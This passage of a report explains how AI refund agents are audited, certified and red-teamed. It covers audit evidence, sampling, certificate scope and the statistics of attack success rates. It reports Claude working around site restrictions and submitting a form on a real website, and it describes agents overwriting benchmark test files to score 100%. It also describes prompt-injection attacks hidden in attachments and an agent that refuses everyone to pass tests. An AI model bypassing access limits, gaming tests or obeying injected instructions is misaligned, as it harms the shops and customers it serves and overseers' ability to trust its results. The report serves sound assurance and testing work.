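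The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For that study, 155 student investigators looked for disclosures by 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 95% or so of employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might have used no such tool, decided its tool was out of scope, or commissioned an audit and kept the result private to limit its legal risk. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

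Nearly all the published audits also reported impact ratios above 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and by a common US rule of thumb, a value below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio for compliance. The researchers suggest that the pattern may arise because an employer with a bad result could decide that the law did not apply to its tool.

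A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found problems even in the audits that employers did publish. The researchers collected all 116 public audits they could find up to early November 2024. Many lacked demographic data, and some used "test data" in problematic ways or relied on metrics that did not reflect how employers used the tools. After allowing for the missing data, the researchers found that the tools could often have fallen below the 0.8 line.

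In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that some of the potential violations concerned the auditor's independence and the data and methods used.

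The department had chosen the 32 companies from published lists of employers with public audits, so its review missed employers that had decided to stay out of scope. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but such evidence would be hard to find under a law that lets employers decide what falls within its scope. The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) cited the Comptroller's findings in a review of rules on AI in employment.

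The comparison with AIUC-1 is imperfect because the incentives differ. An employer in New York saves money and reduces its legal risk by being out of scope, whereas a vendor must put something in scope to get the certificate it wants. The vendor is tempted to submit the version of its agent that is easiest to certify and let customers assume that the certificate covers the rest. But in both cases the company with the most to lose from a bad result chooses what the reviewer sees, and outsiders see results only for the systems it selected.

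### How long a certificate lasts

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and the vendor needs technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. A vendor with an 11-month-old certificate should be able to show results from at least three later rounds of tests.

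AIUC also revises the rubric every quarter. The first update of 2026 changed 26 requirements, about half the number now in force, though some edits may have been small. Two refund agents with unexpired certificates may therefore have met noticeably different criteria, which is a good reason to print the rubric's release date on each certificate.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. *Maintaining Compliance*, from the training site startiso, puts the first surveillance audit, a check that the system still meets the standard, at 9 to 12 months after certification and the second at 21 to 24 months. That schedule is reasonable for a company's policies and responsibilities, which change slowly, but it would be far too slow for an agent, because the vendor could replace the model several times between audits.

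A certificate can also stop applying before it expires. ISO/IEC defines suspension as a temporary restriction of the certifier's statement, for all or part of its scope, and withdrawal as cancellation of the statement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as NABCB reproduces it, the certifier keeps responsibility for both decisions and for restoring a suspended certificate. The requirements and controls in AIUC-1's July release are duties of the vendor, and none describes when AIUC would suspend or withdraw a certificate. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should ask AIUC what happens if the vendor misses or does badly on a quarterly test, and where the public would learn of a suspension.

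### Changes that call for reassessment

A material change is one large enough to cast doubt on an earlier test or audit conclusion. AIUC's proposed definition also includes changes that could alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control or the approved operating envelope. Its examples cover nearly everything in the scope table, along with monitoring, hosting and the number and kind of customers.

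Several companies can make such changes. The vendor might give the agent a tool for sending store credit. A shop might raise its refund limit or start selling jewellery, which attracts more determined fraudsters. The model's developer might adjust its safety settings without the vendor having asked. A change can be material even if nobody touches the system, and AIUC's list includes a new threat, a serious incident or near miss, and a decline in performance. For example, an earlier test result is out of date if someone has since posted a message online that gets refunds out of similar agents.

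Few vendors could afford to repeat the whole assessment after each change. AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment, in which the organisation works out which risks, controls, tests and approvals the change affects and rechecks those. It also has to demonstrate that the change doesn't affect the rest. If a change takes the agent outside its operating envelope, AIUC recommends that the organisation revisit its decision to deploy the agent before expanding its use.

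Under E004 of AIUC-1, the vendor defines which changes need formal approval. E004's examples include the choice of model, material changes to the main prompt, the addition or removal of guardrails, and a 10% shift in evaluation scores. Such a shift triggers only the vendor's own approval, and E004 does not mention recertification.

The 10% example also depends heavily on what the vendor measures. In the earlier red-team test, the refund agent resisted 488 of 500 hostile messages and paid out on 12. If its resistance fell by 10%, it would resist 439 and pay out on 61, about five times as many. A new version that paid out on 40 would stay within the 10% because its resistance would have fallen by less than 6%, even though payouts had more than tripled.

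If the vendor counted successful attacks instead, a 10% change from 12 would be just over one refund. Two extra refunds would then require approval, even though chance alone could easily produce two. The vendor should therefore specify the evaluation, the metric, and whether 10% means a relative change or percentage points.

### A model swap six weeks after certification

Suppose the refund vendor gets its certificate on March 1 and replaces the model on April 12. In the vendor's own tests before the swap, the new model wrote better replies but paid out on 40 of 500 hostile messages.

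| Date | What happens | What a reader of the certificate sees |
|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Outside testers finish; 12 of 500 hostile messages produce a refund | No certificate yet |
| March 1 | AIUC issues the certificate | A certificate valid for 12 months |
| April 12 | The vendor replaces the model | The same certificate |
| May 15 | The next quarterly test is due | The same certificate, and a new test report if the vendor shares it |
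| March 1, a year later | The certificate expires | A date that has passed |

If the vendor follows AIUC-1, it will have a record of the swap. E004 lists model selection as a change that needs approval, and C002 requires internal testing before the vendor deploys such a change. An auditor could later ask for the approval and the test results. But neither requirement obliges the vendor to tell AIUC, the auditor or its customers about the swap. The vendor's contract with AIUC may do so, and its insurance policy may separately require notice to the insurer.

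Much of the audit evidence should still apply after the swap. The payment tool still rejects refunds above $100, the agent's account has the same permissions, and the vendor still has a plan for handling incidents. To rely on these findings, the vendor should compare the configuration before and after April 12 and show that only the model changed. If the new model comes from a different developer, the vendor must also check how that company handles customer data and where it processes it. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should also remain valid if the vendor followed its own change procedure.

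When a vendor replaces the model, the earlier behavioural evidence no longer applies. The model affects all six of AIUC-1's outside tests, so a targeted reassessment means repeating all six. Filters that the vendor tuned to the old model's mistakes also need checking, because the new model may make different mistakes.

The agent now handling refunds can run until May 15 without an outside test. That gap is 33 days, and it would have been almost three months if the vendor had swapped models the day after a quarterly test. At the attack rate assumed earlier, expected losses would rise from $2,400 to $8,000 a month while the certificate stayed the same.

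A reader can discover the mismatch only if the scope statement names the model. A shop could then ask which model the agent runs on today and learn that the certificate describes an earlier system. Under the vague statement, the vendor could keep advertising its "customer-service agent" as certified without being clearly wrong. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board includes a better arrangement, in which a record marks each system as approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. If AIUC's certificates carried such a status, this one should have been marked "due for reassessment" from April 12.

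The vendor could avoid most of the gap by having outsiders test the new model on a copy of the agent, with a working payment tool and dummy accounts, while the old model continues to serve customers. A shop or insurer can require this in its contract, with an exception for emergencies, such as when the model's developer withdraws the old version at short notice.

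## How an auditor checks the controls

Once the scope statement defines which system the certificate covers, an auditor checks whether that system has the controls it should have and whether they work. At the refund vendor, the auditor looks at settings, reads records and talks to staff. Trying to trick the agent is a separate job for testers.

### From gap assessment to certificate

The process usually begins with a gap assessment, in which somebody compares the vendor's controls with the rubric and lists what is missing. Under AIUC-1, AIUC does this and helps the vendor fill the gaps, while Schellman describes itself as an assessor only. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 aren't allowed to give such help, because it would create a conflict of interest. The first stage of their audit partly serves as a gap assessment, since the auditors must warn the company of anything that could count as a failing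 in the second stage. They can also postpone the second stage if the company isn't ready.

The auditor then requests evidence and interviews staff. Interviews are most useful for finding out what people do when the official procedure is inconvenient. An auditor might ask a support manager and an engineer separately, "Who can raise the refund limit?" and then look up who has actually raised it. The answers are weak evidence on their own because staff want the company to pass, but they show the auditor where to look.

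Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, auditors must tie each nonconformity (ISO/IEC's term for a failing) to a specific requirement, describe the evidence in detail, and discuss it with the company to make sure the evidence is accurate. They may not suggest a cause or a solution, or relabel a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement". The auditors record any disagreement that remains.

The company then analyses the cause and proposes a correction. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate. If it cannot do so within six months, it must repeat the second stage. If the nonconformity is minor, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan. A company can therefore hold a new ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while it still has known minor failings.

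The auditors give the company a report containing their findings, any departures from the audit plan, unresolved issues, a recommendation and a disclaimer that they saw only a sample of the available information. People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant certification. Under AIUC-1, AIUC makes that decision. Outsiders normally see only the certificate, so an insurer that wants to know about open failings has to ask for the report.

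### Strong and weak evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence for the refund limit from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the auditor sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | A document that limits refunds to $100 | Engineers may never have built the limit |
| Screenshot | A picture of a settings page showing $100 | It may show a test system, or a setting that someone has since changed |
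| Live configuration | The setting in the running system, opened while the auditor watches | It shows one moment, and some refunds may take a route that skips the check |
| Log sample | Records of real refunds over three months | The log may be incomplete, and perhaps no customer asked for too much |
| Re-performance | The payment tool's response when the auditor requests $101 on a dummy order | It covers only the cases the auditor tries, on that day |

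Policy text and screenshots are nearly always the weakest evidence, but the order of the other three depends on the question. Re-performance is the best evidence that the limit works today, but only the log can show whether it worked in December, so a careful auditor uses both. It also matters who picks the evidence, since ten refund records that the auditor chose at random are better evidence than fifty that the vendor chose.

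BSI describes its part of AIUC-1 as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. That description would fit an audit based mostly on documents or one based mostly on evidence from the running system. A buyer can ask which kind of evidence the auditor used for the few controls that limit the largest losses.

### A control that exists and a control that worked

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type I report, a CPA firm gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

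If the refund vendor switched on its $100 limit the day before the audit, the limit could pass a Type I examination. If an engineer had turned the limit off for a weekend in December to clear a backlog of complaints, a Type II auditor would have a good chance of noticing, because the change history and refund records for that weekend would fall within the period the audit covers.

A first AIUC-1 certificate may be closer to Type I for some controls. The vendor spends part of the process filling gaps, so a control it adds in the third week of a six-week process has at most four weeks of records when the auditor finishes. Schellman's account mentions no minimum time a control must have run. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC itself recommended that evidence from real deployments demonstrate both design and operation. An insurer reviewing a first certificate should therefore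 ask when the vendor switched on each important control. By the first renewal, the vendor should have a full year of records.

### Auditing the refund limit

Under the scope statement from the previous section, the payment tool allows refunds of up to $100, and shop staff must approve anything larger. Suppose the auditor examines the three months from November to January, when the agent handled 41,000 refunds, 1,200 of them above $100. The auditor might ask for:

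- the payment tool's live configuration and the code that enforces the limit;
- the history of changes to both, with the name of whoever approved each change;
- a list of the accounts that can change the limit;
- a record of every refund, with its order, amount, time and approver;
- the payment processor's own statement for the same three months.

The processor's statement shows whether the vendor's records are complete. If it lists 41,017 refunds and the vendor's log lists 41,000, 17 refunds are missing from the log. The auditor should find out why before relying on the rest of the log.

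Software enforces the $100 limit by applying the same rule every time, so the auditor doesn't need a large sample to test it. They can read the configuration, confirm from the change history that nobody altered it during the period, and try a few awkward cases, such as a refund of $101, a second refund on the same order and a twenty-first refund within an hour. They can also search all 41,000 records for any refund above $100 without an approver, which takes little more work than searching a few dozen.

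Auditors have to check staff approval differently because people are inconsistent. A search can confirm that each of the 1,200 large refunds has a name in the approval field, but not that the person looked at the order before the refund went out. To check that, the auditor has to draw a random sample and read the messages and timestamps. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for "appropriate sampling" but doesn't set a sample size, and AIUC's refund example lists records of tool calls without giving one either. Audit firms often examine about 25 items for a control that operates many times a day, and more if a lot depends on the control.

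The sample size limits what the auditor can conclude. If a fraction p of all approvals were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 25 random approvals would be (1 − p)²⁵. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 11%, so an auditor who finds no faults in 25 approvals can rule out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 11%.

| Approvals examined | Faulty approvals found | Highest failure rate still plausible | Faulty approvals among 1,200 at that rate |
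|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% | 135 |
| 25 | 1 | 18% | 212 |
| 60 | 0 | 5% | 58 |
| 60 | 1 | 8% | 92 |

Suppose the auditor examines 60 approvals and finds one exception, an approval that a shop employee gave four minutes after the payment. At that rate, about 20 of the 1,200 approvals would be late, though there could plausibly be as many as 92. But the cause matters more than the rate. If the employee paid the refund by hand during a system failure and documented it afterwards, the auditor could check the other refunds from that day and treat the problem as limited to the failure. If the payment tool sends money without waiting for approval, the control never worked, and the other 59 approvals were on time only because the staff were quick.

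A single exception to the automatic limit is worse. One unapproved refund of $108 among the 41,000 would be a tiny failure rate, but it would mean the tool has a flaw. The tool might, for example, compare the price of the goods with the limit and add the shipping cost afterwards. Anyone who noticed could exploit this on every order with expensive shipping. The auditor should report the control as failed until the vendor has fixed the code and the auditor has retested the case.

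Readers of a SOC 2 Type II report would see the exception even if the CPA firm's overall opinion was favourable, but a certificate would not show it.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report suggested logging this text to document and monitor agents. AIUC objected that the text can give false assurance, and pointed out that the report acknowledges in an annex that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took.

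AIUC wants auditors to rely on execution records instead. These cover what the agent received and retrieved, each tool call with its parameters and result, the permissions it used, the outcome of each automatic check, any human approval or override, and what happened as a result.

Suppose the agent writes that it refunded a customer because her lamp had arrived broken. An auditor cannot independently confirm that this was why the model made the refund. The execution record contains an order number, an amount, a card and the result of the limit check, and the auditor can compare each with the shop's order database and the processor's statement. If the order belonged to somebody else, the refund was wrong, even if the explanation sounds sensible.

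The written reasoning can still help an investigator. If it mentions an instruction from a customer's attachment, the investigator can start there. AIUC accepts summaries of a model's reasoning as a supplement if readers treat them as unverified. It also warns that storing the full text can create privacy and security risks.

### When the company withholds something

Before an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the certifier must ask the company whether it will withhold any relevant material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work, because it is confidential or sensitive. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, it must tell the company that the audit cannot take place until they have arranged access.

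This rule from ISO/IEC 42006 still leaves a lot to the certifier's judgement. If the refund vendor refused to show the payment tool's code, the auditor could still watch the tool reject a $101 request and search the refund records. If the vendor withheld those records too, the auditor could not reliably tell whether the limit had worked in December. The certifier also has a commercial reason to decide that it has seen enough. A certificate does not have to list withheld material, so a buyer should ask what the auditor requested and did not get.

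### The AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for AIUC.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
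|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the system, some internal documents, and the company's written statements | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
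| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

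When Brundage and colleagues published the levels in January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. They estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the levels above several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

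Much of this does not fit a refund agent. The vendor does no large training runs for an auditor to account for, and it probably can't open the underlying model to inspection because another company owns it. Few vendors of customer-service software could justify even the cost of AAL-1.

The distinction between error and fraud also applies to audits of AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch intentional deception. An auditor who spends a few weeks at the refund vendor will probably notice a badly configured limit, but might well miss the deception if the vendor prepared a clean copy of its system for the audit. This matters to insurers because a company that wants cheaper cover has a motive to look safer than it is.

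Two practices from the higher levels would be easy to copy. At AAL-2, auditors verify that the system they examined is the one the company deploys. At the refund vendor, they could compare the version numbers of the prompt, model and payment tool with those in the live service. At AAL-3, certifications automatically degrade after a material change, as the vendor's would have after the model swap in April. The payment tool is ordinary software that the vendor owns, so the auditor can have complete access to the refund limit even with almost no access to the model.

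### How long an audit takes

A certifier auditing against ISO/IEC 42001 cannot simply choose how long the audit takes, because ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) has a binding annex on audit time. A second annex gives worked examples and is only informative. The figures below come from a draft of *JIS Q 42006*, JSA's Japanese translation. Japan adopted the final version (JSA, 2026) in August 2026 without changing the technical content of ISO/IEC 42006.

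The calculation of audit time starts with the number of people who work on the company's AI at any stage of its life cycle. The annex then sets a number of eight-hour auditor-days, depending on whether the company produces AI systems, provides or uses them, or has several roles.

| People involved | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
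| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6.0 days | 11.5 days |
| 86–125 | 12.0 days | 8.0 days | 16.0 days |
| 426–625 | 16.5 days | 11.0 days | 22.0 days |

The certifier adjusts the base audit time for the number of regulatory frameworks, AI systems, high-risk uses, outside contracts and extra controls. In one worked example, a medical-device company has five people working on AI and several roles, which gives a base time of 6.5 days. Two extra regulatory frameworks add 2 days, a second type of AI system adds 1, three contracts beyond the first five add 0.3, and five extra controls add 0.5. The total is 10.3 days. Certifiers may use other methods. The Irish certifier NSAI, for example, scores similar factors, applies percentages to the base time and explains the calculation to the client before the contract.

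Companies should check which people the certifier includes in the headcount. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises including outside vendors, but the annex counts only the company's own staff and contract workers, not external service providers.

If the refund vendor had 30 people working on its agent and counted as a producer, its base audit time would be 8.5 days. Selling in both the United States and the European Union might add a day for a second regulatory framework, bringing the total to 9.5 days. The auditors should normally spend at least 70% of that time, nearly seven days, examining the company in person or remotely, and the rest planning and writing. Each yearly surveillance audit would take about three days, and recertification after three years would take at least six.

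Schellman's estimate of the usual time for AIUC-1, four to eight weeks, cannot be compared directly with these figures because it is calendar time and includes AIUC's gap assessment, the vendor's repairs and the technical tests as well as the audit. Two auditors could do 9.5 auditor-days of work in about a week, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certification takes much longer from start to finish because the company needs time between the stages and time to correct what the auditors find.

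Schellman's description does not give the number of auditor-days in an AIUC-1 audit, a figure that would be very useful to a buyer. If the audit took five auditor-days, the auditor would average 47 minutes on each of the 51 requirements, including writing the report. That is enough time to read a policy and look at a screenshot, but not to reconcile three months of refunds with a payment processor's statement. A vendor commissioning an audit can ask for the quotation to include the number of days and how many the auditor will spend on the live system and its records.

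## How an agent is tested and what the scores show

The audit does not show whether a customer can talk the agent into refunding $90 for a lamp he never returned. To find out, testers stage hundreds or thousands of conversations with the agent, count how many go wrong and report the failures to the vendor to fix.

### Threat model and scenarios

A test campaign starts with a threat model, a written description of who might make the agent fail, what they want and what they can reach. For the refund agent, it might include a customer who lies about a broken lamp and a fraudster who hides instructions in an attached invoice. It might leave out a rogue engineer at the vendor, because the auditor already checks who can change the prompt. The testers and the vendor also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. For example, they need to decide whether a refund on day 31 under a 30-day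 policy is a failure or an acceptable courtesy.

The instructions testers receive also affect what they find. Testers told only to get money out of the agent may not notice that it also reveals addresses. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) studies this effect using past exercises and controlled simulations. A buyer can ask for the instructions along with the scores.

Testers often build scenarios from real incidents. AIUC models each of its simulations on one, according to Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds an AIUC-1 certificate. For the refund agent, the incidents described earlier might lead to these scenarios:

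| Real event | Scenario | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund rule | A customer asks about a return that the policy doesn't cover | The agent promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer |
| A customer-service agent approved refunds against policy | A customer with a 45-day-old order asks five times, more upset each time | The agent pays |
| A browser agent obeyed text on a webpage | An attached invoice contains instructions addressed to the agent | The agent pays, or reveals another customer's data |
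| None; this is ordinary business | A customer with a valid claim asks for $40 | The agent refuses |

Public incidents include only failures serious enough for outsiders to hear about. The vendor's own near misses supply some of the missing cases. For example, if a shop employee once stopped a $400 refund that the agent had recommended for a forged receipt, the test should include that receipt.

The last row is there because an agent that refuses everybody would pass the other three. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found this flaw in τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking alone. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38%, while one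 built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks for agents. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Leading AI companies use these benchmarks, so a private test suite that no outsider has examined could easily be worse.

Singapore began its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to work out how outside firms should test finished applications. The government agency IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or intended to go live, and the outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model. The foundation argues that the right standard depends on the setting, since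 a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk.

According to Singapore EDB, the country's economic development agency, the organisers also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The pilot gathered practitioners' experience and did not compare methods in an experiment, so this conclusion is informed opinion. It is still a reason to be wary of fully automated testing that nobody from the business helped to design.

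IMDA followed this with a draft of a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. The consultation version covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*. A refund that an agent sends by simple mistake does not fit neatly into any of these four categories. In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation also opened a permanent testing programme that connects companies with specialist evaluators, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*.

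### A safe copy of the tools

Testers should run hostile scenarios where a successful attack does no damage. Otherwise, a campaign of 5,000 attempts at up to $100 each could in principle cost a shop $500,000.

Even the companies that develop the models have had trouble keeping agents from doing things they should not do on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

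In an earlier failure, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A vendor that hires testers should name one person in the contract who is responsible for isolating the test environment. Before the first run, that person should confirm that the agent cannot reach any outside address.

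For the refund agent, the safe copy needs invented customers and orders, a simulated payment processor and an email server that delivers nothing. The testers also have to restore the data after every run, because a second attack on order 1047 shows very little if the first attack has already refunded it.

The agent must not be able to reach the answers either. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing a single job. Using a fixed copy of the test environment also keeps results comparable over time. In OSWorld, another benchmark, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because real websites had changed since the benchmark was created. This lowered the best open-source agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

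A copy can differ from the real service in ways that matter, such as an old prompt or a missing filter. Schellman and Limebear say AIUC avoids this by testing the production system, but neither explains how AIUC stops a successful attack from having real effects. A vendor could give the testers dummy customers in the live service and have the payment processor discard any refunds to those customers. Testers should use the copy for attacks that might affect real customers, such as attempts to read their records.

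### Attack success rates

The model behind an agent usually generates text partly at random, so an attack message that fails once may work on the next try. Testers run each scenario several times for this reason. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the prohibited result. If the attempts in the earlier example were independent, the observed rate of 2.4% (12 of 500) could plausibly reflect a true rate of about 1.2% to 4.2%.

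A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2.4% chance of success, ten attempts have a 22% chance of producing at least one refund, and a hundred have a 91% chance. The vendor can reduce these chances by locking accounts that send suspicious messages. A good test report therefore gives the success rate within 10 and within 100 attempts, with any such lock switched on.

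The largest public test of this kind at the time was a competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. The agents had simulated tools, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 violations of the agents' policies, and every model failed repeatedly.

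The participants could attack directly, by writing to the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in data that it would read.

| Prohibited result | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuing a forbidden objective | 7.0% | Not tested |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
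| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The row on prohibited actions matters most for the refund agent. It suggests that the vendor was wise not to give the agent access to product reviews, and that testers should spend much of their time on attachments.

The denominator matters when comparing such figures, because a vendor could honestly advertise a rate per session or per attempt. The rates here are per user session, and the overall rate was 12.7%. The rate per attempt was only 3.4% (62,000 violations in 1.8 million attempts), presumably because participants often made several attempts in a session.

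Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one attempt per setting, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of the settings. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so these rates measure how well such attacks carry over to other models and do not predict how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed.

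For an insurer, the more worrying result is that attacks which beat the most resistant models tended to beat the others too, and that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. This is direct evidence of accumulation risk. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so it isn't safe to apply the percentages to agents on sale today.

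A later contest better shows what layers of defence can do. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes ten days in September 2025 in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, which had a simple guardrail, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several defences in sequence. These are percentages of players who eventually succeeded, not of attempts. The layers helped, but a defence that about a third of skilled players can beat in ten days is a poor reason to remove the cap on refunds.

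### Who grades the results

In the 2025 competition, automated judges made the first decision on each attack, and human experts reviewed appeals. Participants had good reason to appeal wrongly rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, so the remaining errors probably made the success rates somewhat too high.

A short program can grade many tests of the refund agent. It compares the payment records before and after each run and checks any refund against the policy. Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders also look at records that should not have changed. That would catch an agent that correctly refuses a refund and then cancels somebody else's order.

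A program can't easily tell whether an agent promised a customer a refund. People can, but they are slow, so testers often use a second AI model as a grader. It can read 5,000 conversations overnight, but it also makes mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a model that nobody had validated as a grader accepted empty replies as correct on some tasks. Together with a flaw in text matching, this inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. A grader also reads the same hostile text as the agent, so an instruction that misleads the agent may mislead the grader too.

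Testers can correct for a grader's errors if they know how often it makes them. Suppose a model flags 50 failures in 5,000 conversations, an observed rate of 1.0%. Earlier checks have shown that it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of conversations in which the agent behaved properly. If p is the true failure rate, then

0.010 = 0.80p + 0.005(1 − p)

so p = 0.005 ÷ 0.795, or about 0.63%. That is about 31 real failures. The grader caught 25 of them, missed 6, and added about 25 false alarms.

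The estimated failure rate depends heavily on how often the grader flags good conversations by mistake. If it wrongly flagged only 0.2% of them, the same 50 flags would imply a true failure rate of about 1.0%. If it wrongly flagged 1.0%, all 50 could be false alarms, with no real failures. A score from a model grader therefore means little unless the tester also reports the grader's error rates.

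A person can reread the 50 flagged conversations in an afternoon and remove the false alarms. Finding the missed failures is much harder, because there are only 6 among the 4,950 apparent passes, and someone who reread 200 of those at random would most likely find none.

The tester can better measure how many failures the grader catches by giving it conversations that people have already judged to be failures. If it catches 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, though the true share could be anywhere from 66% to 90%. Two people should judge these conversations separately, because people also disagree about what counts as a promise.

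### Severity, repair and retest

Testers rate the severity of failures as well as counting them, because a leaked customer list is worse than a wrongly refunded delivery charge. The rating should reflect the worst harm the same failure could plausibly cause, rather than the damage in the test. A tester who tricks the agent out of $15 has found a serious problem if the trick works on every order up to $100.

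AIUC-1 leaves the severity scale to the vendor, which should set one that suits its business and use it to assign each repair an owner and a deadline. This is reasonable, but it lets a vendor lower its count of severe failures by adjusting the scale. An insurer comparing two agents should read the worst few conversations from each and rate them on its own scale.

The quality of the repair matters more than its speed. After the forged-invoice attack succeeded, the vendor could block the phrase the attacker used, which would stop that attack and few others. It could also have the payment tool reject any refund until the carrier has scanned the return parcel, which works even if the model treats a forged invoice as genuine.

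In the retest, the testers should repeat the original attacks, then try variants the vendor hasn't seen. If 50 of these variants all fail, the true success rate for that type of attack could still be as high as 5.8%, by the same 95% standard used for the auditor's samples. The testers should also rerun the ordinary requests, because a vendor can quickly block almost any attack by making the agent refuse more customers.

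Scores from before and after repairs measure different things. Suppose 12 of 500 attacks succeed and the vendor fixes the flaws that let them through. If the testers then rerun the same 500 attacks, the final score will almost certainly be zero. The test report should give both scores and the number of new attacks in the retest. AIUC recommends that the evidence for a high-risk deployment include findings, their severity, repairs, retests, and any exceptions with their expiry dates.

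### What certified companies have published

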